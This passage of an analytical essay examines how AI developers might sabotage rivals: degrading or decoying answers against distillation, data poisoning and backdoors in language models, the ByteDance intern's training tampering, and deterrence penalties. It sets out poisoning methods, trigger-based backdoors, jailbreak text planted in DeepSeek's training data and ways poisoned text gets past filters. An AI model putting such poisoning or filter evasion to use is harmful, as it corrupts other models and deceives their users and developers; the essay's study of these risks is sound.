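At least one of the agencies' claims does not fit the known dates. They wrote that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Two of the American models they list came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had already published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating, but that would not resolve the conflict with the period they gave. The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out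 the cost of the copied data. The date problem weakens that objection, but it doesn't refute the accusation of large-scale copying, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made separately.

Goldstein and Salib cite DeepSeek's cheap training run as part of their evidence for fast following. If fast following depends heavily on copied answers, a leading developer that stops the copying also lengthens its lead. The defense would then be worth far more to the leader than the subscription fees it loses from banned accounts, so it would have a commercial reason to apply the defense widely.

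### How altered answers spoil a copy

Training adjusts a student model to make the teacher model's words more likely, so the student picks up the teacher's habits along with its answers. Some habits are more useful to learn from than others, and a developer can remove the most useful ones, for example by hiding or shortening the teacher's reasoning. The developer can also have the teacher word its answers in a way that is almost as useful to a reader but less useful for training a student.

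Yash Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a method of this second kind in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one at random. The method changes the odds before the draw:

new weight of a word = its usual probability × e^(λ × harm)

Here "harm" is an estimate of how much training on a word would damage the student, and λ sets how strongly the developer favors harmful words. Suppose only two words are possible. The model normally picks the first, which has no harm, 60% of the time and the second, which has a harm of 1, 40% of the time. With λ at 0.2, the second word's share rises to about 45%. With λ at 1, it rises to 64%, so the model now usually writes the word it would normally pick less often. A higher λ does more damage to the student but lowers the quality of what ordinary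 users read.

The developer can't see the copier's student model, so it estimates the harm on its own small model. This works only if both models respond to the same words in similar ways. In one of the group's tests, on school mathematics problems, a student trained on altered answers scored roughly half as well as one trained on ordinary answers, while the teacher's score barely changed. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* presents a method meant to remove that small loss for ordinary users.

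To decide whether altered answers amount to sabotage, the student model's score should be compared with that of a student that never copied, rather than one that copied successfully. Suppose a student solves 40% of a set of problems before copying and would solve 60% after training on ordinary answers. If altered answers bring it to 45%, the copier has still gained a little. If they bring it down to 25%, the copier would have done better not to train on answers from Claude or GPT, and the developer has gone beyond defense.

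The changes the agencies suggested should mostly count as protective, because the answers remain correct. A careful copier can also limit its loss by first training a small model on a sample of the data and discarding the data if the result is poor. It then loses some time and the money it spent on the data, but its finished model is no worse.

### Who can notice?

Altered answers work best if the copier doesn't detect them, and the agencies reported that the Chinese companies already run systems to check for such countermeasures. Suppose that the alteration lowers the share of test questions a model gets right from 75% to 70%. A copier could reliably detect this with about 1,250 questions sent through a suspected account and as many through an account that the developer has no reason to suspect. That is almost nothing in a campaign of 13 million exchanges. (If the final answers stay correct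 and only the reasoning changes, such a test finds nothing, and the copier has to train a small model to see the difference.)

An ordinary customer is much less likely to notice. It may send a few dozen requests a day, usually without already knowing the answers, and it has no second account to compare. A drop from 75% to 70% would look like bad luck. A developer that weakens answers secretly may therefore deceive customers it wrongly suspects for longer than it deceives the copiers it is targeting.

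### Decoy tools

A decoy avoids some of this problem because it leaves the answers unchanged. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made public the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Readers found a setting that could add fake tools to the information exchanged with the model. A tool here is an action the model can request, such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary users would not need the fake tools, but a rival that recorded the exchanges and trained on them could end up with a model that tries to use tools that do not exist.

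The decoys therefore do little harm to honest customers, even those whom the developer wrongly suspects. They could harm a copier more than a weakened answer would, because a model that keeps requesting nonexistent tools may perform worse than one that was never trained on the data. In that case the decoys would meet the strict definition of sabotage, although the copier would have to break Anthropic's terms to be harmed. The code showed that Anthropic had built the defense, but not how often Anthropic used it or whether it harmed any rival's model. The leak also made the decoys less effective, since a copier that knows about them can remove them from its data.

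### What mistakes cost

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the amount of harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99%. The Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes the fall to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. These figures leave out any copying that moved to routes Anthropic has not found. Still, they count against Lambert's suggestion in June that developers could not fully protect their models' reasoning without making the models much less intelligent.

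According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), fewer than 0.1% of the classifiers' results were false positives, though Anthropic can charge customers for requests that it wrongly blocks. A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how common copying is. Suppose it means that the classifiers wrongly flag one legitimate request in 1,000, and that they catch 90% of copying. The outcome for a million requests would be as follows:

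| Share of requests that are copying | Copying requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Legitimate share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |

If copying is rare, most flagged requests are innocent even with very good classifiers. A developer can reduce the errors by waiting for a pattern over many requests before it acts, as the agencies' advice to watch whole accounts implies, but copiers get more unweakened answers in the meantime.

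The harm from each mistake depends on what the developer does next. A customer whose request is blocked loses some time and asks someone else, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. Suppose that wrongly blocking a customer costs them $1, wrongly weakening their answer costs them $20, and the developer gains $10 more from altering an answer than from blocking the request when it really comes from a copier. In the first row of the table, secretly altering answers instead of blocking requests gains the developer an extra $9,000 and costs innocent customers an extra $19,000. In the second row, the developer's extra gain is $90,000, and the extra cost to innocent customers is still about $19,000. Secret alteration is therefore much easier to defend where copying is common or the developer has strong evidence, which is a good reason to prefer Hsiao's high-confidence standard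 to mere suspicion.

The developer doesn't pay that $19,000 itself, at least until its customers find out. The Next Web criticized the agencies' advice because every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. SecureWorld added that any company that uses a model heavily may wonder whether it is getting the full product, now that the advice is public.

A developer has less reason to correct the classifiers when they wrongly flag AI companies than when they wrongly flag other customers. Weakening the answers of a hospital or a bank by mistake risks losing a customer and gains the developer nothing, but the same mistake with a competing developer that pays for access and keeps to the terms slows that rival down. Paying rivals could therefore end up with worse answers than other customers, even if nobody at the developer ever decided to harm them.

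## Whether a training run can be harmed unnoticed

Weakened answers can harm only the rivals who receive them. To harm any other rival, a saboteur would have to reach the training run itself, through its data, its computers or the people who operate them. Researchers have published experiments on tampering with data, and a Beijing court has ruled on a case in which an intern interfered with his own company's training.

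### Weakening a model or planting a behavior in it

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to harm the model that learns from it (sabotage) or to steer it (subversion). People often confuse these two aims. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes several degrees of subversion, from a political slant to a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. In the most advanced form, the model would secretly work toward the attacker's goals without any trigger, but Banerjee and Aarne think models cannot yet do this.

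A developer that wants to overtake a rival needs sabotage that weakens the rival's model. A backdoor would not do this, because a model with one does as well on tests, and sells as well, as a model without one. The developer could still gain if the backdoor's discovery frightened the rival's customers away, but the gain would come from the scandal rather than from a weaker model.

Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because developers constantly measure their models' performance. However, a backdoor can stay dormant through all those measurements.

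Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, AI systems with goals of their own, and terrorists as possible attackers, but not rival companies. They think states are the most likely, though they doubt that even states would bother to sabotage models at current levels of ability. They also leave out criminals who want money, because stealing a model or demanding a ransom pays better than damaging one. That reasoning doesn't extend to competitors, because a developer that moves up a rank earns more from its own customers and doesn't have to find someone who will pay for the damage. Still, there is no publicly known case of one AI developer tampering with another's training.

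### What 250 documents can do

Researchers studying data poisoning had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make attacks impractical as training sets grow. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment testing whether a fixed number of documents would be enough (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

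Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training text in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, making the models produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

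Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for them. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the post-training that every commercial model goes through. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

However, outsiders can get material into a real developer's training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator who put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text let users get around the model's safeguards. This was also subversion, and R1 remained a strong model.

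### Why general ability is harder to lower

Souly and colleagues wanted the rest of the model to keep working, since a backdoor is useful only if nobody notices it. When they poisoned the data for a later stage of training, the models did about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean data. A competitor trying to hold a rival back would count that as a failure, because it would need the rival's model to perform worse.

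So few documents probably suffice because the trigger appears almost nowhere else, so the model learns about it only from them. But training data contains an enormous number of correct sums, and 250 wrong ones would hardly affect what a model learns about arithmetic. To make the model worse at arithmetic, a saboteur would probably need more bad data as the amount of good data grows, which researchers used to assume was also true of backdoors.

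Nobody has published what share of the training data a saboteur must supply to weaken a frontier model. Suppose it is 0.1%, and the rival trains on 100 trillion tokens, the figure Banerjee and Aarne use for a very large model. The saboteur would then need 100 billion tokens, or about 60 million documents of the length used in the experiment. Generating the text with an AI model at $1 per million tokens would cost $100,000. It would be harder to publish 60 million documents where the rival will collect them and to get them past its filters.

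Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to publish 1,000 times as much. A backdoor would then take 250,000 documents instead of 250, which is still a tiny share of the web. But the saboteur in the example would need 60 billion documents, as much text as the rival's entire training set.

Real filters may do much worse against text designed to get through them. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment on post-training data in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Strict filters also discard good text, so a developer that fears poisoning may end up with a worse model even if nobody attacks it.

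A developer can also train a small model on a sample of its data before the expensive run. This is a poor way to find a backdoor, because a 1% sample would contain only two or three of the 250 documents, and even 100 were too few to have an effect. It should detect sabotage better, because data that is 0.1% bad overall is also about 0.1% bad in the sample. The test might still miss errors in advanced subjects that a small model could not have learned anyway.

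### Data that everyone shares

A saboteur who poisons the public web can't choose who trains on it. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited the archive and found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly meant to influence the output of AI models. If so, its operators want as many models as possible to be trained on it. Wikipedia is another shared source, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text.

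A developer that planted bad text on websites to weaken a competitor would find the same text in its own training data. It could keep a list of the planted pages and exclude them, but the list would miss copies and paraphrases on other websites. The list would also be evidence, and the developer would have to tell the engineers who prepare its data about it or lie to them. The one advantage over attacking a single competitor is that the text could harm several rivals at once, so fewer would benefit from an attack they took no part in.

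Poisoning shared data makes more sense for people who don't train models. In January 2026, activists launched Poison Fountain, a campaign urging website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* attributes the idea to research showing that a small amount of malicious data can be enough to affect a model. If that research was on backdoors, it does not show that the campaign can make models generally worse. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. The campaign's effect on any model is unknown. Publicity may help it recruit websites, but developers can also use that publicity to learn what to look for.

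A saboteur could damage one rival's private post-training data without affecting its own or anyone else's, but it would need an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check such data less carefully than text from the web.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of tampering with training involved an insider, and no one has alleged that he was working for a competitor. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed Tian Keyu, a master's student at Peking University who had been an intern at the company since 2021.

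The case became public that October through Chinese social media, where some posts put the damage at up to $10 million (Fortune, 2024). According to *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training but said claims of more than 8,000 affected chips and losses of over $10 million were seriously exaggerated. The company also said he had disrupted a research project in its commercialization technology team without affecting official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024).

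ByteDance said in an internal notice in November 2024 that Tian had been dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources, and had written and altered code to attack its training jobs in June and July. It sued him in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses, and a public apology. Lawsuits between companies and employees are common in China, but Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it was unusual to sue an intern, and for so much.

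The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Reports of the ruling say he also forfeited his wages, while Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus the company's legal costs. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, when *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), compared the competing accounts.

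On a podcast that month, Tian said he had stopped or stalled another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing power and shutting down their work, and that their manager had done nothing about it. He admitted that his response was wrong, but denied that he had been short of chips or had touched anyone else's experiments.

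Less than 13 hours later, a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters appeared online that named five former colleagues as witnesses. 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarizes it. The colleagues say the tampering lasted from March to July and affected two projects. The first was a small image-generation project with fewer than 100 chips. The second was Goku, a video-generation project that received a growing share of the team's chips while Tian was working on another project. Goku's training broke down every day or two at first, and later could hardly run for two or three hours. During the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock.

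The colleagues say they thought the faults were ordinary, and that some of them began to doubt their own technical judgment. They also allege that Tian attended the meetings about the faults and changed his code in response to what the others were checking. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to 凤凰网 about the new allegations when it published its report.

According to the colleagues, the search ended quickly once they suspected a person. On July 30 someone noticed strange code on one machine, and login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. The next day a colleague found more code like it in Tian's folder.

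If ByteDance is right about the motive, this case resembles the one Lazear described, except that the reward was chips instead of higher pay. Tian's own account describes something closer to punishment than to sabotage.

The tampering required almost nothing beyond the access Tian already had. The damage was somewhere between a few stalled programs and the loss of months of a team's work. The court's award doesn't show how large it was, because the award was for breach of contract and, by Tian's account, the judges based it on his wages and the legal costs. The case did not end his career, and by October 2026 he had raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company, which investors valued at $200 million.

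### Ordinary failures as cover

Goku's engineers had good reason to suspect their equipment first, because a few extra failures in a large training run would not have looked suspicious. 虎嗅 cites Meta's figures for the 54-day Llama 3 run, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours.

But a few more failures would not have delayed Meta much either. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so when a run is interrupted they lose only the work since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. If they lose an hour each time, a saboteur would have to cause about 720 extra interruptions to delay the run by a month. Training would then stop nearly three times as often as it did for Meta. The engineers would certainly notice, though, as at ByteDance, they might spend a long time looking for a technical cause.

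It is harder to judge whether a developer would notice harm to a run that finishes on time but produces a slightly worse model. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, wasting 10% of a rival's computing power sets it back by about a month. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance tests to reveal a loss of ability. But an interviewee in Fortune (2025), talking about models made less helpful to certain users, said that it is fairly easy to notice when a model does not respond at all, but harder when it is "just handicapped".

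A developer can detect sabotage from a model's test results only by comparing them with how well the model should have done. Developers estimate that from smaller runs, and the estimates have errors. If a model falls slightly short, the obvious explanation is that a new method worked less well at large scale than expected. How large a loss a frontier developer would overlook is unknown, because nobody has published an experiment on it. Banerjee and Aarne expect one crude kind of tampering, directly damaging the model's weights, to be noticeable because performance would drop suddenly compared with the last saved copy.

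Records of who logged in and who changed what make it much easier to find a saboteur afterward, though they don't prevent the sabotage. They help only if someone thinks to check them and the saboteur can't alter them.

### What a competitor could expect

A competitor could poison public data at little cost, and the poisoning would be hard to trace. On present evidence, the competitor could expect at most to plant a backdoor, which would leave the rival's model as capable as before. Lowering the model's general ability this way would take far more poisoned text, and the saboteur would risk harming its own model too.

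If the ByteDance colleagues' account is accurate, an insider could delay a rival by weeks or months. A competitor could easily afford to pay one. In the earlier example with a $100 billion prize spread, a month's delay was worth about $10 billion, far more than any engineer earns. But the competitor would have to approach the rival's employees, and any of them could report the offer. An employee who accepted would leave traces in the rival's records and could later name whoever had paid.

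A cloud company that trains its own models and rents machines to a rival could sabotage the rival's training without recruiting any of the rival's employees. Its own engineers maintain the machines, and it keeps some of the records the rival would need to find out what went wrong. It would still need its own staff to keep quiet, but among a developer's competitors, it has the best opportunity to make sabotage look like an ordinary fault.

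## When the risk of being caught makes sabotage unprofitable

Sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault carries little risk for the saboteur. The tournament model used so far leaves out the risk of being caught. If we add a chance of detection, we can calculate the penalty that would make sabotage unprofitable and compare it with the penalties that companies and their employees have faced.

### Adding detection to the model

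Two equally good developers are competing for first place. Delaying the rival by a month raises a developer's chance of winning by g(0), so without penalties the delay is worth g(0) times the prize spread. Now let p be the chance, for each month of delay caused, that someone catches and identifies the saboteur. A caught saboteur pays a penalty F and also loses the prize. Since the two developers are level, the saboteur had an even chance of winning, and losing that chance costs it half the spread on average. A little sabotage does not pay if

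g(0) × spread ≤ p × (F + spread/2)

Dividing by p and rearranging gives the penalty that deters equals:

F ≥ spread × (g(0)/p − 1/2)

We can ignore the direct cost of sabotage here because the first few days of delay cost almost nothing to cause in the earlier example. If those days aren't profitable, longer delays aren't either, since each further day costs more to cause and the saboteur would lose a better chance of winning if caught.

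With g(0) at 0.10, as before, the condition gives these penalties:

| Chance of being caught, per month of delay | Penalty needed with a $100 billion spread | Penalty needed with a $12 billion spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $950 billion | $114 billion |
| 5% | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $6 billion |
| 20% | None | None |

If the chance of being caught is 20%, losing the prize is enough to cancel the gain from sabotage. The delay raises the saboteur's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and a 20% risk of forfeiting a 50% chance of winning lowers it by the same amount. At a 5% chance of being caught, the saboteur must also face a penalty worth 1.5 times what the winner gains.

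A smaller penalty still reduces sabotage. With a 5% chance of being caught and a penalty of $50 billion, a developer facing an honest rival would cause about one month of delay, compared with two and a half months if it could never be caught.

Developers that are behind are harder to deter than leaders. In the same example, a developer 3.4 months behind has a 20% chance of winning, and its rival has 80%. Delaying the other by a month raises either developer's chance by about seven percentage points, but the leader has four times as much to lose. The threat of losing the prize therefore deters the leader once p reaches about 9%, while p has to reach 35% to deter the developer that is behind.

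The condition also assumes that the risk of being caught grows with the delay, which is reasonable for sabotage campaigns, since a long one leaves more traces than a short one. But a competitor that tries to bribe a rival's engineer runs much of its risk in the first conversation, whatever the engineer later does. In that case, a penalty that deters small acts of sabotage can leave large ones worthwhile. Suppose the whole attack carries a 10% risk of being caught, the penalty is $50 billion and the bribe itself is cheap. A one-month delay then loses slightly more on average than it gains, but a three-month delay is clearly profitable because it raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 77% at the same risk.

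### Fines that don't grow with the prize

The penalty needed to deter sabotage is a multiple of the prize spread, so a fixed fine stops working once the spread grows large enough. At a 5% chance of detection, an $18 billion fine is enough to deter equally matched developers competing over a $12 billion spread. If the spread grows to $100 billion, the same fine is about an eighth of what is needed.

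Taking away the prize avoids this weakness, because the loss grows with the prize. But AI has no referee who can withhold the prize, and customers and investors may stay with a company after a scandal. If a caught saboteur keeps its winnings, the penalty has to be at least g(0)/p times the spread. In the example, that is $200 billion at a 5% chance of detection and $50 billion at 20%.

A fine can't take more than a company has. If paying $40 billion would bankrupt a developer, a $150 billion fine would deter it no more than a $40 billion fine. The probability of being caught, p, would have to be at least 11% to deter that developer, even if it also lost the prize when caught.

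### Discovery without a culprit

Most of the difficulty is in p, because the victim has to notice the harm, recognize it as deliberate and establish who caused it. Suppose a developer notices deliberate harm 80% of the time but can prove who was responsible in only one of every 20 cases it notices. Then p is 4%, and deterring sabotage when the spread is $100 billion requires a $200 billion penalty. Noticing every case would raise p only to 5%. Proving who was responsible in one of every 10 cases it notices, instead of one in 20, would raise p to 8% and reduce the required penalty to $75 billion.

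A victim that discovers sabotage can repair the damage and go back to a saved copy of its model, even if it can't identify the saboteur. A saboteur that expected to cause a month's delay may then cause only a week's. This makes the attack less rewarding, but an unidentified saboteur goes unpunished and can try again.

Once ByteDance's engineers suspected a person, they could search their own company's login records. A developer that suspects a competitor can't search the competitor's records, and if it has several rivals, it may not know which one to accuse.

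In a laboratory contest that Amegashie describes, players sabotaged each other less when the experimenters revealed who had done it. He suggests that being known as a saboteur hurts a person's social standing. Players may also have feared revenge, which is possible only when victims know whom to blame. In the judo championships, where a referee can see the act, fighters unfairly broke up their opponents' attacks considerably more often after the rule change reduced the penalty for doing so.

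### Stealing from a rival

Most of the well-documented cases between competitors are thefts of information, which are not sabotage in the strict sense. These cases still show how such acts are discovered and what consequences the people responsible face.

The St. Louis Cardinals and the Houston Astros, two American baseball clubs, both used data to choose players. The Astros kept their scouting reports, statistics and contract details in a private online database. An Astros employee had worked for the Cardinals and had handed in his laptop and its password to Christopher Correa, later the Cardinals' director of baseball development. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former St. Louis Cardinals Official Pleads Guilty to Houston Astros Computer Intrusions*, Correa used a variation of that password to get into the employee's new accounts. From March 2013 he read the Astros' rankings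 of players before the annual draft and their notes on trade talks with other clubs. When the Astros changed all their passwords a year later, he found the new ones in the employee's email.

The breach became public in June 2014, when the Astros' general manager said that hackers had got into the club's servers and published material from them online, according to AP's *Baseball front office hacker sentenced to four years in jail*. The Comeback, a sports website, reports that the prosecutor believed Correa was also behind that leak. If he was, he went beyond stealing the notes to damaging a rival, since publishing them embarrassed the Astros and gave the Cardinals no new information. The leak also drew attention to an intrusion that had gone on for more than a year.

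Correa hid his identity during the intrusions but later admitted to them, and agreed with prosecutors that the intended loss was about $1.7 million. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay $279,038. Major League Baseball banned him for life and made the Cardinals pay the Astros $2 million and give up their top two draft picks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MLB fines Cardinals $2 million, strips them of draft picks* (2017). The league's commissioner accepted that the club had not authorized the intrusions but still held it responsible, according to CNN's *Cardinals fined, must give up draft picks after Astros hacking scandal*.

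Several Ticketmaster executives knew about their company's intrusions into the computer systems of Songkick, a Brooklyn startup that helped artists sell some of their tickets directly to fans. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ticketmaster Pays $10 Million Criminal Fine for Intrusions into Competitor’s Computer Systems* quotes an executive who said the goal was to "choke off" the startup and win back one of Songkick's main clients. A former Songkick employee, by then working for Ticketmaster's parent company, supplied passwords he had kept. At one meeting he logged in to a Songkick system in front of at least 14 colleagues. He also showed them how to find web pages that Songkick had drafted but not yet published, so they could see which artists planned to use Songkick and try to talk them out of it. Ticketmaster later promoted him and gave him a raise.

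Ticketmaster's hacking was theft rather than sabotage, because Songkick's systems kept working. Ticketmaster used what it learned to compare its own product with Songkick's and to compete for the same artists. Radio X's *Ticketmaster agrees to pay $10M fine in Songkick hacking scandal* (2020) reports that the criminal inquiry followed allegations by Songkick itself. In 2018 Ticketmaster paid $110 million to settle Songkick's lawsuit and acquired what remained of the startup. That sum reflected more than the hacking, because the lawsuit was part of a wider fight over Ticketmaster's dominance, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ticketmaster to pay $10 million fine over hacking charges* (2020) describes. The criminal fine came two years later, with an agreement that prosecutors would drop the charges if the company complied with its terms. The head of the division involved pleaded guilty separately.

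The theft of Google's AI secrets is the closest of these cases to frontier AI. Linwei Ding was a software engineer who worked on the systems Google uses to train its models. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and eventually took more than a thousand. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. During that time he discussed a senior job with one Chinese startup and founded another. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance so that Ding appeared to be at work while he was in China.

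Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023. Ding said he had only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup, searched his earlier activity, and found the rest. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years in prison, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets, each carrying up to ten. The copying did not make Google's own models worse, so this case too was theft rather than sabotage.

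### Damaging a rival

The attack on Lonestar, a mobile phone company in Liberia, meets every condition for sabotage. Avishai Marziano, the chief executive of Lonestar's main competitor, Cellcom, hired a British hacker named Daniel Kaye for $10,000 a month. The Business Standard's *The hacker who took down a country* recounts how Kaye took control of a huge number of poorly protected security cameras and used them to flood Lonestar's network with traffic. He attacked it at least 266 times between October 2016 and February 2017. The attacks did not improve Cellcom's own network, but Lonestar's internet service slowed and then stopped, and the largest hospital in the capital was offline for about a week.

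Kaye told German prosecutors that the aim was to annoy Lonestar's customers into switching to Cellcom, and added, "There aren't that many options in Liberia." The diversion ratio, meaning the share of customers leaving Lonestar who would go to Cellcom, was high. Few other rivals would share the benefit, so Lonestar had little of the protection from sabotage that Konrad argues a large field provides.

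Lonestar almost certainly noticed the attacks, but nobody in Liberia traced them. Kaye had assumed no one would care about a Liberian company and made little effort to hide. Then his software accidentally crashed Deutsche Telekom customers' routers while trying to spread to more devices. The German police followed a username to an email address and then to his Facebook page. After they broke into his phone, he confessed and named Marziano.

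A London court sentenced Kaye to 32 months in prison in January 2019. British police had arrested Marziano in 2017 and released him without charge. Lonestar sued, and in 2023 the High Court held both men, a Cellcom employee and two companies liable. According to Lonestar's barristers, from Brick Court Chambers (2023), Marziano also had to pay exemplary damages, which are meant to punish.

Lonestar had claimed about $50 million. It won $3.6 million for lost profits and $0.7 million for expenses, according to One Essex Court's *Commercial Court delivers judgment in first ever cyber attack claim*. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains, in *Lonestar wins just under $4.5m for Orange cyber attacks* (2023), that Lonestar had not kept technical records of the effect of many of the attacks, and that the court attributed most of the company's losses to its weakening market position. The judge, Foxton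 (2023), found in *Lonestar Communications Corporation LLC v Daniel Kaye* that Lonestar's only factual witness, an executive, had overstated how much he knew at the time and was ready to tailor his evidence to the company's case. Because Lonestar had turned down a better settlement offer, it also had to pay part of the other side's legal costs.

An AI developer would have even more trouble proving its loss than a phone company, which can at least count the customers who leave. A developer whose training run went badly would have to show how good the model would otherwise have been, and its own forecasts of that are uncertain.

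In 2015 two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software, told Reuters that the company had secretly tried for over a decade to make competitors' programs treat harmless files as dangerous. The accusation remains disputed. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* lists Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets, and says that some of their programs deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The alleged method relied on antivirus companies sharing information about dangerous files. A company that accepts a competitor's verdict without checking it will repeat any mistake the competitor plants.

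The former employees said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks partly to punish smaller competitors for copying his software. TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015) reported the company's reply that it had "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors" into such errors. Kaspersky also said his own company had been a victim of such tricks. In Krebs on Security (2015), the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, said both Dr.Web and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose others who accepted shared information blindly.

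If the former employees were right, the campaign did damage. It resembles the decoy tools in Claude Code in that it affected only companies that copied, but here their customers, who had copied nothing, lost files. Those customers would have had a better antivirus program if its maker had never copied, so the alleged campaign is indefensible. The case also shows that sabotage can be discovered without establishing who did it. Executives at the three large companies had told Reuters that someone was trying to cause such errors, but did not say who. Former insiders made the public accusation, and no known penalty followed.

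### What the penalties were worth

None of these penalties would matter much to a developer in a race for a $100 billion spread. Ticketmaster's $10 million criminal fine was the maximum, $500,000 for each of 20 offenses, according to Infopackets' *Ticketmaster Fined $10M for Hacking Competitor*. In the example, a $10 million fine on top of losing the prize lowers the chance of detection needed to deter sabotage from 20% to 19.996%. Adding the $110 million settlement lowers it to 19.95%.

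Compensation has a different weakness. Courts base it on the victim's loss, not on the attacker's chance of escaping detection. Suppose all of Lonestar's $3.6 million in lost profit had gone to Cellcom. The $4.3 million in damages would make such an attack unprofitable on average only if at least 84% of attackers paid. The actual chance of having to pay must have been far lower, given that the police found Kaye through an accident in Germany.

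The penalties also came late. Major League Baseball punished the Cardinals almost three years after the last intrusion Correa admitted. Ticketmaster paid its criminal fine after five years, and Lonestar waited six for its judgment. If AI developers believe the next few years will permanently decide who leads, a court ruling five years from now could take money from the winner but would be unlikely to reverse its lead.

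The penalties also didn't always fall on the people who stood to gain. The French company Orange agreed to buy Cellcom in January 2016 and took it over that April, before the heaviest attacks. The sellers received about $132 million. Orange says it knew nothing of the attacks until Lonestar complained in 2018, yet its Liberian subsidiary was the only defendant still fighting the case at trial. It is unclear why Marziano continued after the sale, when he had much less reason to care about Cellcom's profits. The decision to commit sabotage is made by people within a company, who may be pursuing a promotion, a bonus or a grudge. A fine on the company deters them only if it leads the company to discourage sabotage, for instance by supervising its staff more closely. Ticketmaster did the opposite and promoted the employee who had the passwords.

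Prison punishes the individual directly, and $10,000 a month looks like poor pay for work that led to a 32-month sentence. A frontier developer could offer an engineer thousands of times as much. But it would need an engineer willing to risk prison and a manager willing to make the offer, and both can already earn a great deal legally. The threat of prison may therefore deter sabotage in AI more than fines of the size courts have imposed so far.

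### Fake reviews as a test of who attacks

Known cases can't show how often companies harm each other, because they leave out the cases nobody discovered. Economists have avoided this problem by studying online reviews, where they can estimate the amount of sabotage statistically without catching anyone.

*Promotional Reviews* (Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier, 2014) compared TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large American cities. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a stay through it. Faking a review on Expedia therefore cost the price of a room and left a record of the booking. If hotel owners were posting fake bad reviews of nearby competitors, the excess of bad reviews on TripAdvisor over Expedia should have been larger for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometer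 than for hotels without one.

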